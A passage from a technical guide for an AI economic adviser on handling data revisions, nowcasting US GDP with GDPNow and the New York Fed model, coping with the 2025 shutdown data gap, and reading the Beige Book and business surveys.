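If revisions are news, both a and b are zero, because the size of the first print gives no clue to what comes next. If the first print contains noise, b is negative, because high first prints tend to fall and low ones tend to rise. Its value is then

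b = −(noise variance) / (true variance + noise variance)

where the variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the true variance measures how much the true figure itself varies from month to month.

A second regression replaces p with the later figure f on the right-hand side, and the pattern reverses. With pure noise, the revision is unrelated to the later figure, so the slope is zero. With news, months end up high partly because of good surprises, so the slope is positive.

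Mankiw and Shapiro found that early revisions to US national output behaved like news, meaning that people could not have predicted them at the first release. In 2008 the economist S. Borağan Aruoba examined a wider set of US series and found that their revisions did not average zero and were partly predictable from what people knew at the first release. An adviser therefore should not assume that what holds for one series holds for another.

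The adviser should not carry its correction over from one period to another either. For the 60 months from 2015 to 2019, the first and third estimates in BLS's table give a b of −0.21, with a standard error of 0.06. A first print 100,000 above average lost about 21,000 of that by the third estimate, the pattern expected when first prints contain noise. For the 36 months from 2022 to 2024, b is −0.01, with the same standard error. Revisions in those years averaged about −19,000 whether the first print was high or low. An adviser that had learned its correction in the earlier period would have marked down the strongest months too much in the later one, and it would have missed that first prints were generally too high.

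This version of the test also understates the noise, because the third estimate still contains most of the first one's sampling error. The benchmark revision corrects more of that error, but it can't be attributed to individual months.

### How much weight a first print deserves

Suppose the adviser reads the June 2025 first print of 147,000 new jobs on the day it appears. Its forecast before the release was 100,000, with a standard deviation of 80,000 for the true figure. It also assumes that the noise in a first print has a standard deviation of 60,000. The forecast and both standard deviations are illustrative.

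The adviser wants an estimate somewhere between its expectation and the print. Write μ for the expected value, τ² for the variance of the true figure around it, σ² for the variance of the noise, and w for the weight on the print:

estimate = μ + w × (p − μ)

With w = 0 the adviser ignores the print, and with w = 1 it believes the print completely. The error in this estimate has two sources, the adviser's own expectation and the noise. If these are unrelated, the average squared error is

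(1 − w)² × τ² + w² × σ²

A larger w shrinks the first term and increases the second. The sum is smallest where its slope with respect to w is zero, so −2(1 − w)τ² + 2wσ² = 0, which gives

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The weight w is the true variance, τ², divided by the sum of τ² and the noise variance. Substituting this into the squared error leaves a remaining variance of (1 − w) × τ².

In thousands of jobs, τ² is 6,400 and σ² is 3,600, so the weight is 6,400 / 10,000, or 0.64. The estimate is 100,000 plus 0.64 of the 47,000 surprise, or about 130,000. The remaining variance is 0.36 × 6,400, or 2,304, so the standard deviation is 48,000 jobs. The weight also equals 1 + b, where b is the regression slope, so a slope of −0.36 gives the same weight of 0.64.

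If revisions to this series are news, the estimate stays at 147,000, because the agency has in effect already done the weighting and an adviser that did it again would throw away information. The uncertainty is then the usual size of a revision. With the slope of −0.21 from 2015 to 2019, the estimate falls in between, at about 137,000.

On August 1, BLS published 14,000, which is 2.4 standard deviations below the estimate of 130,000. If errors followed a normal distribution, the true figure would fall that far below the estimate only about once in 130 months, or eleven years. The 14,000 was also an estimate, but later estimates were even lower.

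One explanation is that 60,000 was too small a figure for the noise. It is close to what the monthly revisions imply, since an average size of 51,000 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 64,000 on a bell curve. But the slides from the Bureau of Labor Statistics give a standard error of about 82,000 for the first estimate. The Cleveland Fed compares first estimates with the latest available figures since 1980, and finds that half of the total revisions fall between −58,000 and +67,000. On a bell curve, that range implies a standard deviation of about 93,000, although some of it will be news. The choice matters:

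| Assumed noise | Weight on the print | Estimate | Remaining standard deviation | Distance down to 14,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 0.64 | 130,000 | 48,000 | 2.4 standard deviations |
| 82,000 | 0.49 | 123,000 | 57,000 | 1.9 standard deviations |
| 93,000 | 0.43 | 120,000 | 61,000 | 1.7 standard deviations |

The estimate changes by only 10,000 jobs, but the later figure goes from a rare shock to the kind of unpleasant surprise the adviser should expect every couple of years.

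The other explanation is that the bell curve has the wrong shape. Revisions averaged 28,000 in 2022 and 181,000 in 2021, and a single bell curve for both kinds of year is too wide for the calm ones and too narrow for the turbulent ones. The adviser can allow for this by assuming a distribution of errors with wider tails, which makes extreme errors more likely. Suppose it thinks there is a 30 percent chance that June 2025 belongs to a turbulent period, in which the noise is 150,000 instead of 60,000. Its estimate then drops only from 130,000 to 126,000, but the probability that the true figure is below 14,000 triples, from 0.8 to 2.4 percent.

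The Cleveland Fed describes the tails of benchmark revisions as "not particularly heavy", which is some evidence against wide tails. But that finding concerns changes after the third estimate, while June's fall came mainly from answers that arrived between the first and second estimates. The record for that period is more uneven.

A lower starting expectation would not have helped much. Horrigan, in *BLS revisions to payroll data are concerning*, argues that the August figures showed economists that the labor market was weakening significantly. If the adviser had suspected this in July and expected only 50,000 jobs, its estimate would still have been 112,000, because the formula gives most of the weight to the first published figure.

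### Discounting the figures before the benchmark arrives

Benchmark revisions are partly predictable because much of the information is already public. Berger points out that insurance counts for three of the four quarters are available by late August, so an adviser can compare them with the survey. In five of the last six years with a negative benchmark, those three quarters had already pointed to an overcount.

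Before the preliminary benchmark of September 9, 2025, Fed governor Waller estimated that revisions would lower recent monthly job gains by about 60,000, according to GuruFocus' *U.S. Job Gains May Shrink After Key Revision* (2025). Wells Fargo expected a total cut of between 475,000 and 790,000, and the investment firm Evercore expected about 625,000. The preliminary cut was 911,000, according to BLS's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2025). All three correctly predicted a downward revision but underestimated its size. Waller's estimate came closest, since the final cut of 862,000 averages 72,000 a month.

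The discount also shaped views on interest rates. *U.S. had almost no job growth in 2025* reports that Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Fed, said the 2025 job figures contained "an overstatement". OPB's *U.S. unexpectedly adds 130,000 jobs in January after a weak 2025* (2026) reports that Waller, anticipating the final revision, said "This does not remotely look like a healthy labor market" and urged a rate cut.

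The direction was right again, as BLS cut total job growth for 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000 in February 2026. But the benchmark measured the error up to March 2025, and the months that mattered for policy came afterwards. For April to December, the February revision lowered job growth by an average of about 15,000 a month, and the preliminary benchmark of August 2026 would lower it by roughly another 7,000. The total of about 21,000 a month is a third of Waller's 60,000 discount. An adviser that kept subtracting the full 60,000 would have estimated steady job losses in months when the current figures show slow growth on average.

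The cause of a revision helps show whether similar ones will follow. Baker's preferred explanation for the large cuts of 2024 and 2025 is that employers may have included immigrants without legal status in their survey answers but left them out of their insurance filings. If so, the gap should narrow as immigration falls, which fits the small revision of 2026. It would also mean the survey was more accurate than the records that replaced it. The evidence is thin. Baker notes that hotels and restaurants, which employ many such workers, had a cut of 0.9 percent against 0.6 percent overall, but says a serious test needs more detailed industry data.

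On August 27, the day before the preliminary figure for 2026 came out, Berger forecast a small upward revision and thought another large cut very unlikely. Nine months of insurance records showed that the survey had undercounted jobs, and BLS had already lowered its figures for the rest of 2025 in February, which left less to correct. The revision was −79,000. Berger was wrong about the likely direction but right that the revision would be small, and the size matters more to a policymaker. Spread over a year, a revision of 79,000 changes each month's job growth by less than 7,000.

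Berger may also turn out to be right about the direction. The insurance records usually rise as late filings come in, so the final benchmark tends to be less negative than the preliminary one. Econbrowser's *So Much for the Manufacturing Employment Renaissance* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs also expects the cut to shrink. In the last three years the final figure was higher than the preliminary one by 119,000, 220,000 and 49,000. Adding the average of those changes to the preliminary −79,000 would give a gain of about 50,000. Three years are too few to rely on, but an adviser in December 2026 has no good reason to discount the job figures for the year to March 2026. For the months since then, it should allow for a benchmark error in either direction, which would be about 26,000 a month if the ten-year average holds.

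Past revisions are also useful in themselves, according to the Cleveland Fed. For each benchmark from 2010 to 2025, its researchers tested whether earlier benchmark revisions helped explain the newly released job figures, after controlling for unemployment and the job figures already published. With the fullest set of past revisions, the relationship was statistically significant every year, although weaker recently. This is a sign of noise. It shows that past revisions contain useful information, but not how much they would improve a forecast.

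Simply adjusting a first print by the average of recent revisions can make it less accurate. On July 3, 2025, the four latest months with a third estimate had been revised down by an average of 52,000 jobs from their first prints. An adviser that subtracted this from June's first print of 147,000 would have got 95,000 and removed about a third of the eventual miss. On April 1, 2022, the same rule would have added 245,000 to March's first print of 431,000, because of the very large upward revisions of late 2021. The third estimate for March was 398,000, so the first print was 33,000 too high and the adjusted figure would have been 278,000 too high.

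The adviser can avoid the worst of this by giving a run of revisions only partial weight as evidence, as it does a first figure. It should also check whether the revisions have a cause that is likely to last. The fast recovery and unusual hiring patterns of late 2021 could not be expected to continue at the same pace.

### Forecasting models that learn from revisions

An adviser could also use a forecasting model trained on past revisions to make the correction. Ahmed (2026) proposes one, VINTAGE-TS, in *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions*. It builds on Chronos-2, a neural network trained on many data series to forecast new ones.

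An ordinary forecasting model uses only the latest value for each past month. VINTAGE-TS also uses the first value in the archive, the total change since then, the time since publication and the number of revisions. It jointly forecasts the first figure published for the next month and the value in force 180 days after that publication. Ahmed treats neither as final, which suits a series like US jobs, where the final revision may come years later.

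The first print and the later value have to be forecast jointly because they are closely related. The variance of the revision is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance, which measures how far they move together. In the June example, first prints have a standard deviation of 100,000 and true figures one of 80,000. A model that treated them as unrelated would give the revision a standard deviation of 128,000. Including the covariance gives 60,000, the figure the example assumed for the noise.

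Such a model learns slowly because it can use a past month as a complete training example only after the 180 days have passed. On July 3, 2025, its newest complete example would have been November 2024, before the 2025 run of downward revisions began. Its inputs could still include the recent revisions, but it would have had to learn what such a run means from older episodes, and there would be few of these because turning points are rare.

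Ahmed has tested the software only on invented data, and nobody has yet shown that the revision history improves this model's forecasts of real job figures. A test on past data would also have to account for the possibility that Chronos-2 was trained on the revised values, which would introduce the same look-ahead bias that affects language models. For now, the simple weighting formula is the safer choice, with the noise estimated from the vintage archive and rechecked each year.

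## Estimating the present before the official figure appears

On December 1, 2026, the adviser has GDP figures through September, but any decision made that day will affect the economy from December onwards. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) won't publish its first estimate for October to December until early 2027. Monthly figures on jobs, retail sales, factory output and construction come out much sooner, and some already cover October. A nowcast combines them into an estimate of GDP growth for the current quarter.

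### From monthly figures to quarterly growth

The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta publishes a US nowcast called GDPNow. It splits GDP into 13 components, forecasts each one largely from the monthly figures that BEA will use, and adds up the results. *Forecasting Challenges in Turbulent Times* (Higgins, 2025), by the model's developer, works through business investment in structures, such as offices and oil wells, for July to September 2025.

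The main tool is a bridge equation, which predicts a quarterly series from a monthly one. For structures other than mines and wells, the monthly series is construction spending, adjusted for prices:

investment growth = 0.95 + 0.97 × construction growth

Both growth rates are quarterly, at an annual rate. Their correlation since 1985 is 0.97, so the bridge is close to perfect. A perfect bridge would have a constant of 0 and a slope of 1.

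In early October 2025, the Census Bureau had published construction spending only up to July. With GDPNow's forecasts for August and September added, spending for the quarter was falling at a 6.8 percent rate. The equation converts this to 0.95 + 0.97 × (−6.8), or −5.6 percent. Mines and wells make up the other 9 percent of structures, and their lower forecasts brought the total to −6.3 percent.

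GDPNow then takes a weighted average of this and a second forecast, which uses only past quarterly GDP figures and came to −1.7 percent. The weights depend on how accurate each method has been when the same amount of monthly data was available. The bridge forecast's weight rose from 21 percent on July 31, early in the quarter, to 88 percent on October 3, when the combined forecast was −5.8 percent.

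### Filling in the missing months

The bridge equation needs all three months of the quarter, but different series end on different dates. Forecasters call this the ragged edge. For example, a month's oil prices may be available before its inflation figure is out (Pfarrhofer, 2020, *Forecasts with Bayesian vector autoregressions under real time conditions*).

GDPNow fills the gaps with a dynamic factor model, adapted from a 2008 paper by the economists Domenico Giannone, Lucrezia Reichlin and David Small. The model assumes that many monthly series share one underlying movement, the factor. For series i in month t:

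x(i, t) = μ(i) + λ(i) × f(t) + e(i, t)

Here μ(i) is the series' average, f(t) is the factor, λ(i) measures how strongly the series moves with the factor, and e(i, t) is the part specific to that series. A second equation predicts each month's factor from its values in earlier months.

A procedure called the Kalman filter starts with that prediction and corrects it with every series that already has a value for the month. It skips the series that don't, so it can handle the ragged edge. The model then uses the estimated factor to forecast the missing values.

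In Higgins' example, the factor f was −0.14 for August and −0.31 for September, where 0 is an average month. GDPNow's equation for annualized monthly construction growth is 0.59 + 10.62 × f, plus an effect from the previous four months. Without that effect, the forecasts are −0.9 percent for August and −2.7 percent for September.

These declines are much smaller than the 6.8 percent for the quarter because a quarter's growth depends on monthly growth over five months. The standard approximation, which the New York Fed also uses, gives May, June, July, August and September weights of 1/9, 2/9, 3/9, 2/9 and 1/9. The two missing months, August and September, therefore had only a third of the weight, and the Census Bureau had already published the data for the other three.

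Early in a month, the factor can be based on very little data. On September 2, 2025, a survey of manufacturers put the August factor well below its forecast. Partly for this reason, the GDPNow estimate fell from 3.5 to 3.0 percent. Later releases raised the August factor again.

### How each release moves the estimate

A new figure changes a factor model's nowcast only if it differs from the model's forecast of it:

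change in nowcast = weight × (published figure − forecast)

Suppose the nowcast for some quarter is 2.6 percent, and one unit of the factor corresponds to one percentage point of GDP growth. The factor is uncertain, with a variance P of 0.25. One unit also corresponds to λ = 100 thousand jobs a month, and the noise in the job figure has a standard deviation of 60 thousand, so its variance R is 3,600. All these numbers are invented. The weight is

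weight = (P × λ) / (λ² × P + R) = 25 / 6,100 = 0.0041 points per thousand jobs

This is the weighting formula used earlier for the first published estimate of job growth, converted into points of GDP. A release gets more weight when the factor is uncertain and less when the release is noisy.

The model forecasts 90,000 new jobs and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes 40,000. The surprise of −50,000 lowers the nowcast by 0.2 points, even though employment grew. It also lowers the forecast for retail sales growth from 0.38 to 0.30 percent, because both series depend on the factor. If retail growth rises by 0.4 points for each unit of the factor and its noise has a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the next two steps look like this:

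| Release | Forecast | Published | Surprise | Weight | Nowcast afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 90,000 | 40,000 | −50,000 | 0.0041 per thousand | 2.4% |
| Retail sales growth | 0.30% | 0.60% | +0.30 | 0.32 | 2.5% |

If retail sales had come out first, their weight would have been 0.50. The job report had already reduced the uncertainty about the factor, so retail sales added less information. The final nowcast is the same in either order.

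A nowcast changes when new data differ from what the model predicted, so it stays the same if a release never arrives. An adviser could mistake the unchanged estimate for a sign that the economy is stable, although the uncertainty has not fallen as it normally would after a release.

### GDPNow and the New York Fed's nowcast

The New York Fed's staff nowcast uses factors for the whole estimate, whereas GDPNow uses the factor only to fill gaps. *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0* (Almuzara, Baker and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with 35 series, including business surveys, prices and the payroll firm ADP's job estimate. Every series depends on a global factor, and some also depend on narrower ones, such as a factor for the labor market. The New York Fed updates its estimate every Friday and publishes probability bands with it, while the Atlanta Fed updates GDPNow six or seven times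 a month.

The same figure can push GDPNow and the New York nowcast in opposite directions. In early September 2025, a trade report showed a surge in imports in July. GDP counts only domestic production, so GDPNow subtracts imports. Its estimate of the contribution from net exports fell by more than 0.4 points. Imports also tend to rise when the economy is strong, so the New York nowcast went up slightly.

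The New York Fed tested its model on the data available at each past date. The table shows the root mean squared error against BEA's first estimate, in percentage points.

| Quarters | Two months before release | One month before | Day before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2006 to 2019 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Late 2020 to early 2023 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.8 |

Before the pandemic, the nowcast became more accurate as data came in, but afterwards it was no more accurate just before the release than it had been two months earlier.

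GDPNow's final estimates missed official GDP growth by an average of 0.51 percentage points from 2014 to 2019 and 0.65 points from 2021 to early 2025, according to the Atlanta Fed (2025). The second average uses a version of the model that corrects for gold imports. Since 2021, estimates made 20 days ahead of the official release have been about as accurate as those made 80 days ahead were before the pandemic.

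These are plain averages, so they are not directly comparable with the table. But Almuzara and colleagues list their model's final estimate for each quarter, and from early 2021 to early 2023 those estimates missed by 2.6 points on average. Even if all of GDPNow's errors from 2021 to early 2025 had fallen in those nine quarters, its average miss there would have been about 1.2 points, roughly half as large. Since the pandemic, GDPNow has clearly been better at predicting BEA's first figure.

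The Atlanta Fed's *GDPNow* page finds no compelling evidence that the model has been more accurate than professional forecasters over its whole history.

Both models predict a figure that BEA will revise. Before the pandemic, the New York model's typical final error was 1.1 points, or 1.4 points when measured against BEA's third estimate.

### The gold imports of early 2025

In late February 2025, GDPNow estimated US growth for January to March at 2.3 percent. On February 28 the estimate fell to −1.5 percent (Pendered, 2025, *GDPNow*), after an advance trade report that day correctly showed a surge in goods imports in January.

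Much of the increase was gold, which its owners were moving into US vaults in case of tariffs. BEA leaves such flows out of GDP because they are investments, not purchases of goods to use. GDPNow subtracted them like any other import. The advance report includes gold bars in "industrial supplies and materials" without listing them separately, so the model could not remove them.

The full report on March 6 showed that gold imports had risen from $13.2 billion in December to $32.6 billion in January, and that this rise accounted for 60 percent of the increase in the goods trade deficit. The Atlanta Fed then ran GDPNow with and without an adjustment for gold, and made the adjusted version standard on April 30.

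Evidence of the problem was available before February 28. According to *The Switch* (Higgins, 2025), Swiss customs figures often come out a week or more before the advance report. They showed that gold exports to the United States reached $17.2 billion in January, up from less than $400 million a month in early 2024. An adviser that checked what was in the import figure could have suspected the problem on the day GDPNow fell.

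BEA first estimated growth for the quarter at −0.3 percent. The last standard GDPNow estimate was −2.7 percent and the gold-adjusted one −1.5 percent, so adjusting for gold halved the error. MishTalk reports that the New York Fed's last estimate was +2.63 percent, which missed by more than either GDPNow estimate, in the other direction.

The largest remaining error in GDPNow came from inventories, which added 2.25 points to growth in BEA's figures but only 0.30 in the model. Companies had imported large amounts of medicines, yet the Census Bureau's inventory figures for March hardly rose. BEA raised them on its own judgment, and GDPNow had no data to predict that decision.

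The headline figure was also a poor guide to domestic demand. In June 2025, Fed chairman Powell said that household spending and private investment together had grown at a 2.5 percent rate in the quarter. An adviser that read −2.7 percent as the start of a recession would have misjudged both the official GDP figure and private demand.

### Machine learning on real-time data

Bridge equations and factor models impose a simple structure on the data. Machine-learning models can find more complicated patterns, but researchers usually test them on revised figures that forecasters did not have at the time.

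Agyekum and Obese (2026), in *Forecasting in the Fog*, test whether the advantage holds on true vintages. They forecast US inflation 3, 6 and 12 months ahead, which is harder than nowcasting but raises the same question. They rebuild the data available each month from ALFRED, the St. Louis Fed's vintage archive, and run four traditional and four machine-learning models on both versions of the data, with more than 200 forecasts for each horizon.

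Switching from revised to real-time data made little difference to accuracy, but the machine-learning models had only a small advantage to begin with. Only gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, showed consistent skill at the longer horizons. The evidence that it beat the Phillips curve, the traditional equation linking inflation to unemployment, was weak even at six months (p = 0.097). At three months, assuming that inflation would stay the same was hard to beat.

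Agyekum and Obese also find that a model relies on different inputs depending on whether it uses revised or real-time data. On revised data, a random forest, another model built from decision trees, relied most on the PCE index, the inflation measure that the Fed targets. On real-time data, it almost ignored that index. They call the reliance on PCE largely an artifact of hindsight.

A simpler explanation may be that the forest ignored PCE inflation because the real-time series was faulty. In their data, the difference between first and final figures for yearly PCE inflation has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, which is implausibly large. Mixing index levels with different base years would explain this, and is a version of the vintage-mixing error that can make employment appear to collapse.

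An adviser that chooses a forecasting model by testing it on revised data may still choose the wrong one for real-time use. Pfarrhofer ran traditional forecasting models of different sizes on US and euro area vintages, and their ranking changed between real-time and final data. Larger models whose equations could change over time were affected least.

No comparable evidence exists yet for pretrained time-series models such as VINTAGE-TS. Ahmed proposes recording and timestamping each forecast before the official figure comes out, to keep hindsight out of future tests. The Atlanta Fed has kept such a record of GDPNow's real-time forecasts since 2011.

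### When the official figures stopped

A US government shutdown lasted from October 1 to November 12, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2025 (FY2026) Government Shutdown* (2026). During the shutdown, the Bureau of Labor Statistics and other agencies stopped collecting and publishing most economic data. The Atlanta Fed said it would keep to GDPNow's schedule but skip updates when no new monthly figures had come out, according to investingLive's *Atlanta Fed GDPNow Q3 estimate 3.8% vs 3.9% prior* (2025).

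GDPNow usually starts on a new quarter about 90 days before BEA's first estimate. For October to December 2025 it started on December 23, when the quarter was almost over.

Some official figures will never exist because BLS did not collect most consumer prices for October, or the household survey answers behind the unemployment rate (O'Trakoun 2025, *Phantom Figures*). The adviser's dated record should mark these figures as never collected, so that no program interpolates between September and November and presents the result as data.

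Private sources provided job estimates before the official figures appeared, but the estimates differed. The table compares three estimates for September 2025 with the figure BLS published on November 20. *Alternative economic data fills gap in government numbers* (Hoffman, 2025) reported the three estimates on October 9.

| Source | What it covers | Jobs in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Carlyle | 277 companies that the investment firm owns, with 730,000 employees | +17,000 |
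| ADP | Private employers, from payroll records | −32,000 |
| Revelio | Online profiles and job postings | More than +60,000 |
| BLS | Survey of employers, including government | +119,000 |

All three were lower than the BLS figure. But the first BLS estimate has a standard error of about 82,000, so sampling error alone could explain Revelio's difference. ADP missed by more. It leaves out government jobs, so the Pew Research Center compared it only with the private part of the BLS figures. BLS put the gain in private jobs at 97,000.

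Coverage mattered even more in October. Quartz reports that Revelio estimated a loss of 9,100 jobs. In December, BLS put the October loss at 105,000, mostly because federal workers who had accepted resignation offers left the payroll. A source that counts only private employers could not have shown those departures, however accurate it was.

The Richmond Fed's *Public and Private Labor Market Data* (2026) compares data from ADP, Revelio and Gusto, a payroll firm for small businesses. Its abstract concludes that private data are fast and detailed but need representative government surveys as benchmarks. The adviser can apply this by fitting another bridge equation, which estimates the official figure from the private one, to the months for which both exist. The equation's typical error then determines how much weight to give the private figure. If two private sources disagree by 90,000 jobs,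 the adviser should widen the margin of error rather than pick the one that fits its forecast.

Private substitutes for inflation data hardly exist, according to Quartz. For October 2025 prices, the adviser had little more than a forecast.

Estimates were still inaccurate just after official data returned. GDPNow's estimate of growth for the last quarter of 2025 was 5.4 percent on January 21, 2026 (investingLive, 2026), and its final estimate was 3.0 percent. BEA published 1.4 percent on February 20, below every forecast in a survey of economists, according to Bloomberg's *US GDP Grows 1.4%, Missing Forecasts on Shutdown, Trade* (2026). The shutdown had lasted almost half the quarter.

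### Which estimate the adviser should use

The adviser can use a published nowcast, build its own, or have the language model estimate growth directly. For US GDP, a published nowcast is the best starting point, and the record of the Atlanta Fed's GDPNow makes it the natural choice. The Atlanta Fed published its past estimates before the official figures, so hindsight can't have improved them. The New York Fed's estimate is a useful second opinion because it uses a different method. When the two are far apart, as in early 2025, the adviser should find out which component explains the gap before relying on either.

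Building a nowcast makes sense where nobody publishes one, as when a finance ministry needs to know this quarter's tax receipts. The adviser should choose the model by its results on true vintages and start with a simple one, such as a bridge equation, which is easy to check. The studies of machine learning give little reason to expect large gains from a more complicated method.

A direct estimate from the language model has the weakest support. When Crane and colleagues asked a 2024 model for a single quarter's GDP growth, its answers varied by more than GDPNow's average error. Newer models may well be steadier, but one with web search is likely to find GDPNow's estimate and repeat it. If the adviser then counts the two as separate evidence, it will be too confident.

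The language model is more useful for checking the nowcast's inputs. On February 28, 2025, it could have seen that trade explained most of the fall, looked up what "industrial supplies and materials" includes, and found the Swiss gold figures. The Atlanta Fed publishes GDPNow's data and parameters in a spreadsheet, so the adviser could also have recalculated the growth estimate assuming normal gold imports.

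Judgment of this kind can help. The Atlanta Fed notes that projections by the Fed Board's staff, who are free to adjust their models, have generally been more accurate than simple statistical ones. But a good explanation for one error does not guarantee a good forecast. In January 2026, Cetina argued in *Is Atlanta Fed GDPNow broken again?* that exports of precious metals were pushing GDPNow too high. Cetina was right about GDPNow but also expected BEA's own figure to come in high, because BEA removes gold from GDP but not silver or platinum. That figure turned out unusually low.

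The adviser should therefore keep the unadjusted nowcast next to its adjusted version, with the date and reason for each change. After a few quarters, it can compare both with BEA's figures to see whether its adjustments have improved the estimate.

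## What reports from businesses and households add

On December 1, 2026, the adviser's newest official figures on jobs and spending describe October. The Federal Reserve's Beige Book, a summary of regional conditions published on November 25, covers October 6 to November 16. Eight of the Fed's 12 Districts had slight to moderate growth and four had no change, according to Liu (2026), in *美联储“褐皮书”：高物价促使美国消费者精打细算*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Employment rose slightly, and households were becoming more cautious about non-essential purchases. If companies had started laying people off in early November, the Fed's contacts could have mentioned it in the Beige Book, nine days before the official job count due on December 4. The Fed also published a Beige Book in October 2025, when the government shutdown had stopped most official statistics.

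### How central banks collect reports

The twelve regional Reserve Banks gather material for the Beige Book eight times a year from their directors, interviews and online questionnaires. They try to assemble a varied set of contacts who can give accurate information, rather than a random sample, according to the Federal Reserve's *Beige Book* page. Methods and response numbers vary by bank. Medill's *Content simple, but impact significant for Fed’s Beige Book report* notes that staff find some contacts by coincidence. About 250 people answer the Cleveland bank's survey, Business Journal Daily reports, while the Minneapolis bank expected more than 5,000 responses from businesses in 2025, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *What Is the Beige Book?* (2025).

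Staff describe the change since the last report as up, flat or down, and its size as slight, modest, moderate or strong. The Reserve Banks take turns writing the national summary. The Fed publishes the report about two weeks before each rate-setting meeting.

The Beige Book draws on data as well as conversations. The Minneapolis Fed, for example, uses weekly unemployment claims, building permits and credit card data. If the adviser's nowcast already includes such figures, part of the Beige Book repeats the same evidence.

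The Bank of England employs regional staff called Agents, who meet hundreds of contacts, from small businesses and community organisations to global companies. They turn what they hear into scores for topics such as employment intentions, and the committee that sets interest rates receives the scores before official data and most business surveys. Until November 2021, according to the Bank's *Definitions for the Agents’ scores*, each score was a weighted average from 12 regional offices, to one decimal place. Now a small group of Agents who specialise in the topic sets it as a whole number, so the smallest possible change is a full point. An adviser that fits a model to the whole series would be mixing two methods.

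The Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA) has run a similar programme since 2001, which its researchers describe in *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025). Staff hold about 900 meetings a year, mostly hour-long interviews with executives, drawing on about 800 active contacts. They write up most interviews within a week. They also score year-on-year changes in demand, jobs, wages and prices from −5 to +5. A score of +2 means an ordinary increase, so an AI adviser would be wrong to treat it as a sign of unusual strength.

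### Surveys of purchasing managers and households

Purchasing managers buy a company's materials, so they see changes in orders early. The Institute for Supply Management (ISM), a US trade association, asks managers at several hundred manufacturers whether new orders, production, employment, delivery times and inventories went up, stayed the same or went down from the previous month. It publishes the results on the first working day of the next month. For each topic,

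index = percentage reporting an increase + ½ × percentage reporting no change

If 25 percent of companies report an increase, 60 percent no change and 15 percent a decrease, the index is 55. Anything above 50 means more companies reported increases than decreases. The Cleveland Fed (2024) subtracts the percentage reporting decreases from the percentage reporting increases, which gives +10 for the same answers.

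The headline ISM figure is the average of the five topics, and slower deliveries count as a sign of strength because they usually mean suppliers are busy. In April 2020 deliveries slowed because the pandemic had closed factories. The delivery index rose to 76 while new orders, production and employment were all below 28, and the headline figure was 41.5. The average of the other four topics was about 33. An adviser should therefore read the components as well as the headline.

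The University of Michigan surveys roughly 1,000 US adults a month for its index of consumer sentiment and publishes a preliminary figure before the month ends. Five questions cover people's own finances, the economy's prospects and whether it is a good time to buy large household goods. For each question, the researchers subtract the percentage of unfavourable answers from the percentage of favourable ones and add 100. They then add up the five results, divide by 6.7558 and add 2, which sets the index to 100 for 1966. The index would be 76 if favourable and unfavourable answers were equal on every question, so a reading of 80 is slightly optimistic.

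These sources also use different comparison periods. The Bank of England compares the latest three months with the same months a year earlier, while the Beige Book describes change since the last report. Suppose a retailer's sales were steady until they fell 10 percent in April, and have since grown by 1 percent a month. In August to October they would still be about 5 percent lower than a year earlier, so the Bank's Agents would be right to give a negative score, and the Beige Book would be right to describe growth.

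### Turning the Beige Book into a number

Researchers now use language models to measure the tone of the Beige Book. Filippou, Garciga and colleagues (2024), in *Regional Economic Sentiment*, used FinBERT, a small model trained partly on financial text, to label every sentence in 468 editions from 1970 to 2024 as positive, neutral or negative. The index for each edition is

tone = (positive sentences − negative sentences) / (positive sentences + negative sentences)

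A report with 30 positive and 20 negative sentences has a tone of (30 - 20) / (30 + 20), or 0.2. Neutral sentences don't count, so a report with 3 positive, 2 negative and 95 neutral sentences also scores 0.2, even though it is almost entirely neutral.

The tone of the Federal Reserve's Beige Book reports fell in recessions, and in 27 of the 64 US recession months studied it was negative in all 12 Districts. The District reports helped identify recessions, but the national summary added nothing significant to them for the current month or later ones. Since 2021 the summary has also been more upbeat than the average District report. An AI adviser should therefore read all 12 District reports, which takes seconds.

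The result doesn't depend on FinBERT. Gascon and Martorana (2024), in *The Beige Book and the Business Cycle*, counted positive and negative words from fixed lists, and the resulting indexes also did well at detecting a recession under way.

### Forecasting recessions and GDP from tone

Filippou and colleagues used all the data at once, which tends to make a model look more accurate than it is. A follow-up, *Forecasting US Recessions in Real-Time Using Regional Economic Sentiment* (2025), repeated the exercise using only the data a forecaster would have had at the time. The researchers used data up to the end of 1984 to estimate the chance of recession in January 1985, then added each new Beige Book in turn until 2025. The simple average of the 12 Districts worked best. Given a random recession month and a random month of growth, it would assign the recession month the higher probability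 of recession 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is impressive, but it rests on only four US recessions in those 40 years.

The model has since become unreliable. Treating any probability above 26 percent as a warning worked best over the whole period, but the Cleveland Fed (2025) reports that the estimates passed 50 percent in three episodes (November 2022, October and November 2023, and April 2025). No recession followed any of them. New tariffs explain the 2025 episode, but the earlier two had no obvious cause. Before 2021 the tone moved with GDP growth and inflation. Afterwards neither had a significant effect, while the estimated effect of the Fed's interest rate was five times as large. Borrowing costs seem to have made business leaders, like consumers, gloomier than the economy's output would suggest.

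*The Beige Book's Value for Forecasting Recessions* (Burke and Nelson, 2025) compared the Beige Book's tone with two kinds of market data, share prices and the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. The paper fitted its models to roughly the first third of the period since 1970 and tested them on the rest. Adding tone to market data improved forecasts of recessions within three months. The combined model caught the 1990 recession, which market data alone missed, and gave fewer false alarms in 2022 and 2023. For recessions within six months, tone was redundant once the model included market data. For recessions within twelve months, tone reduced false alarms but delayed the warning of the 2008 recession, which market data had signalled well in advance.

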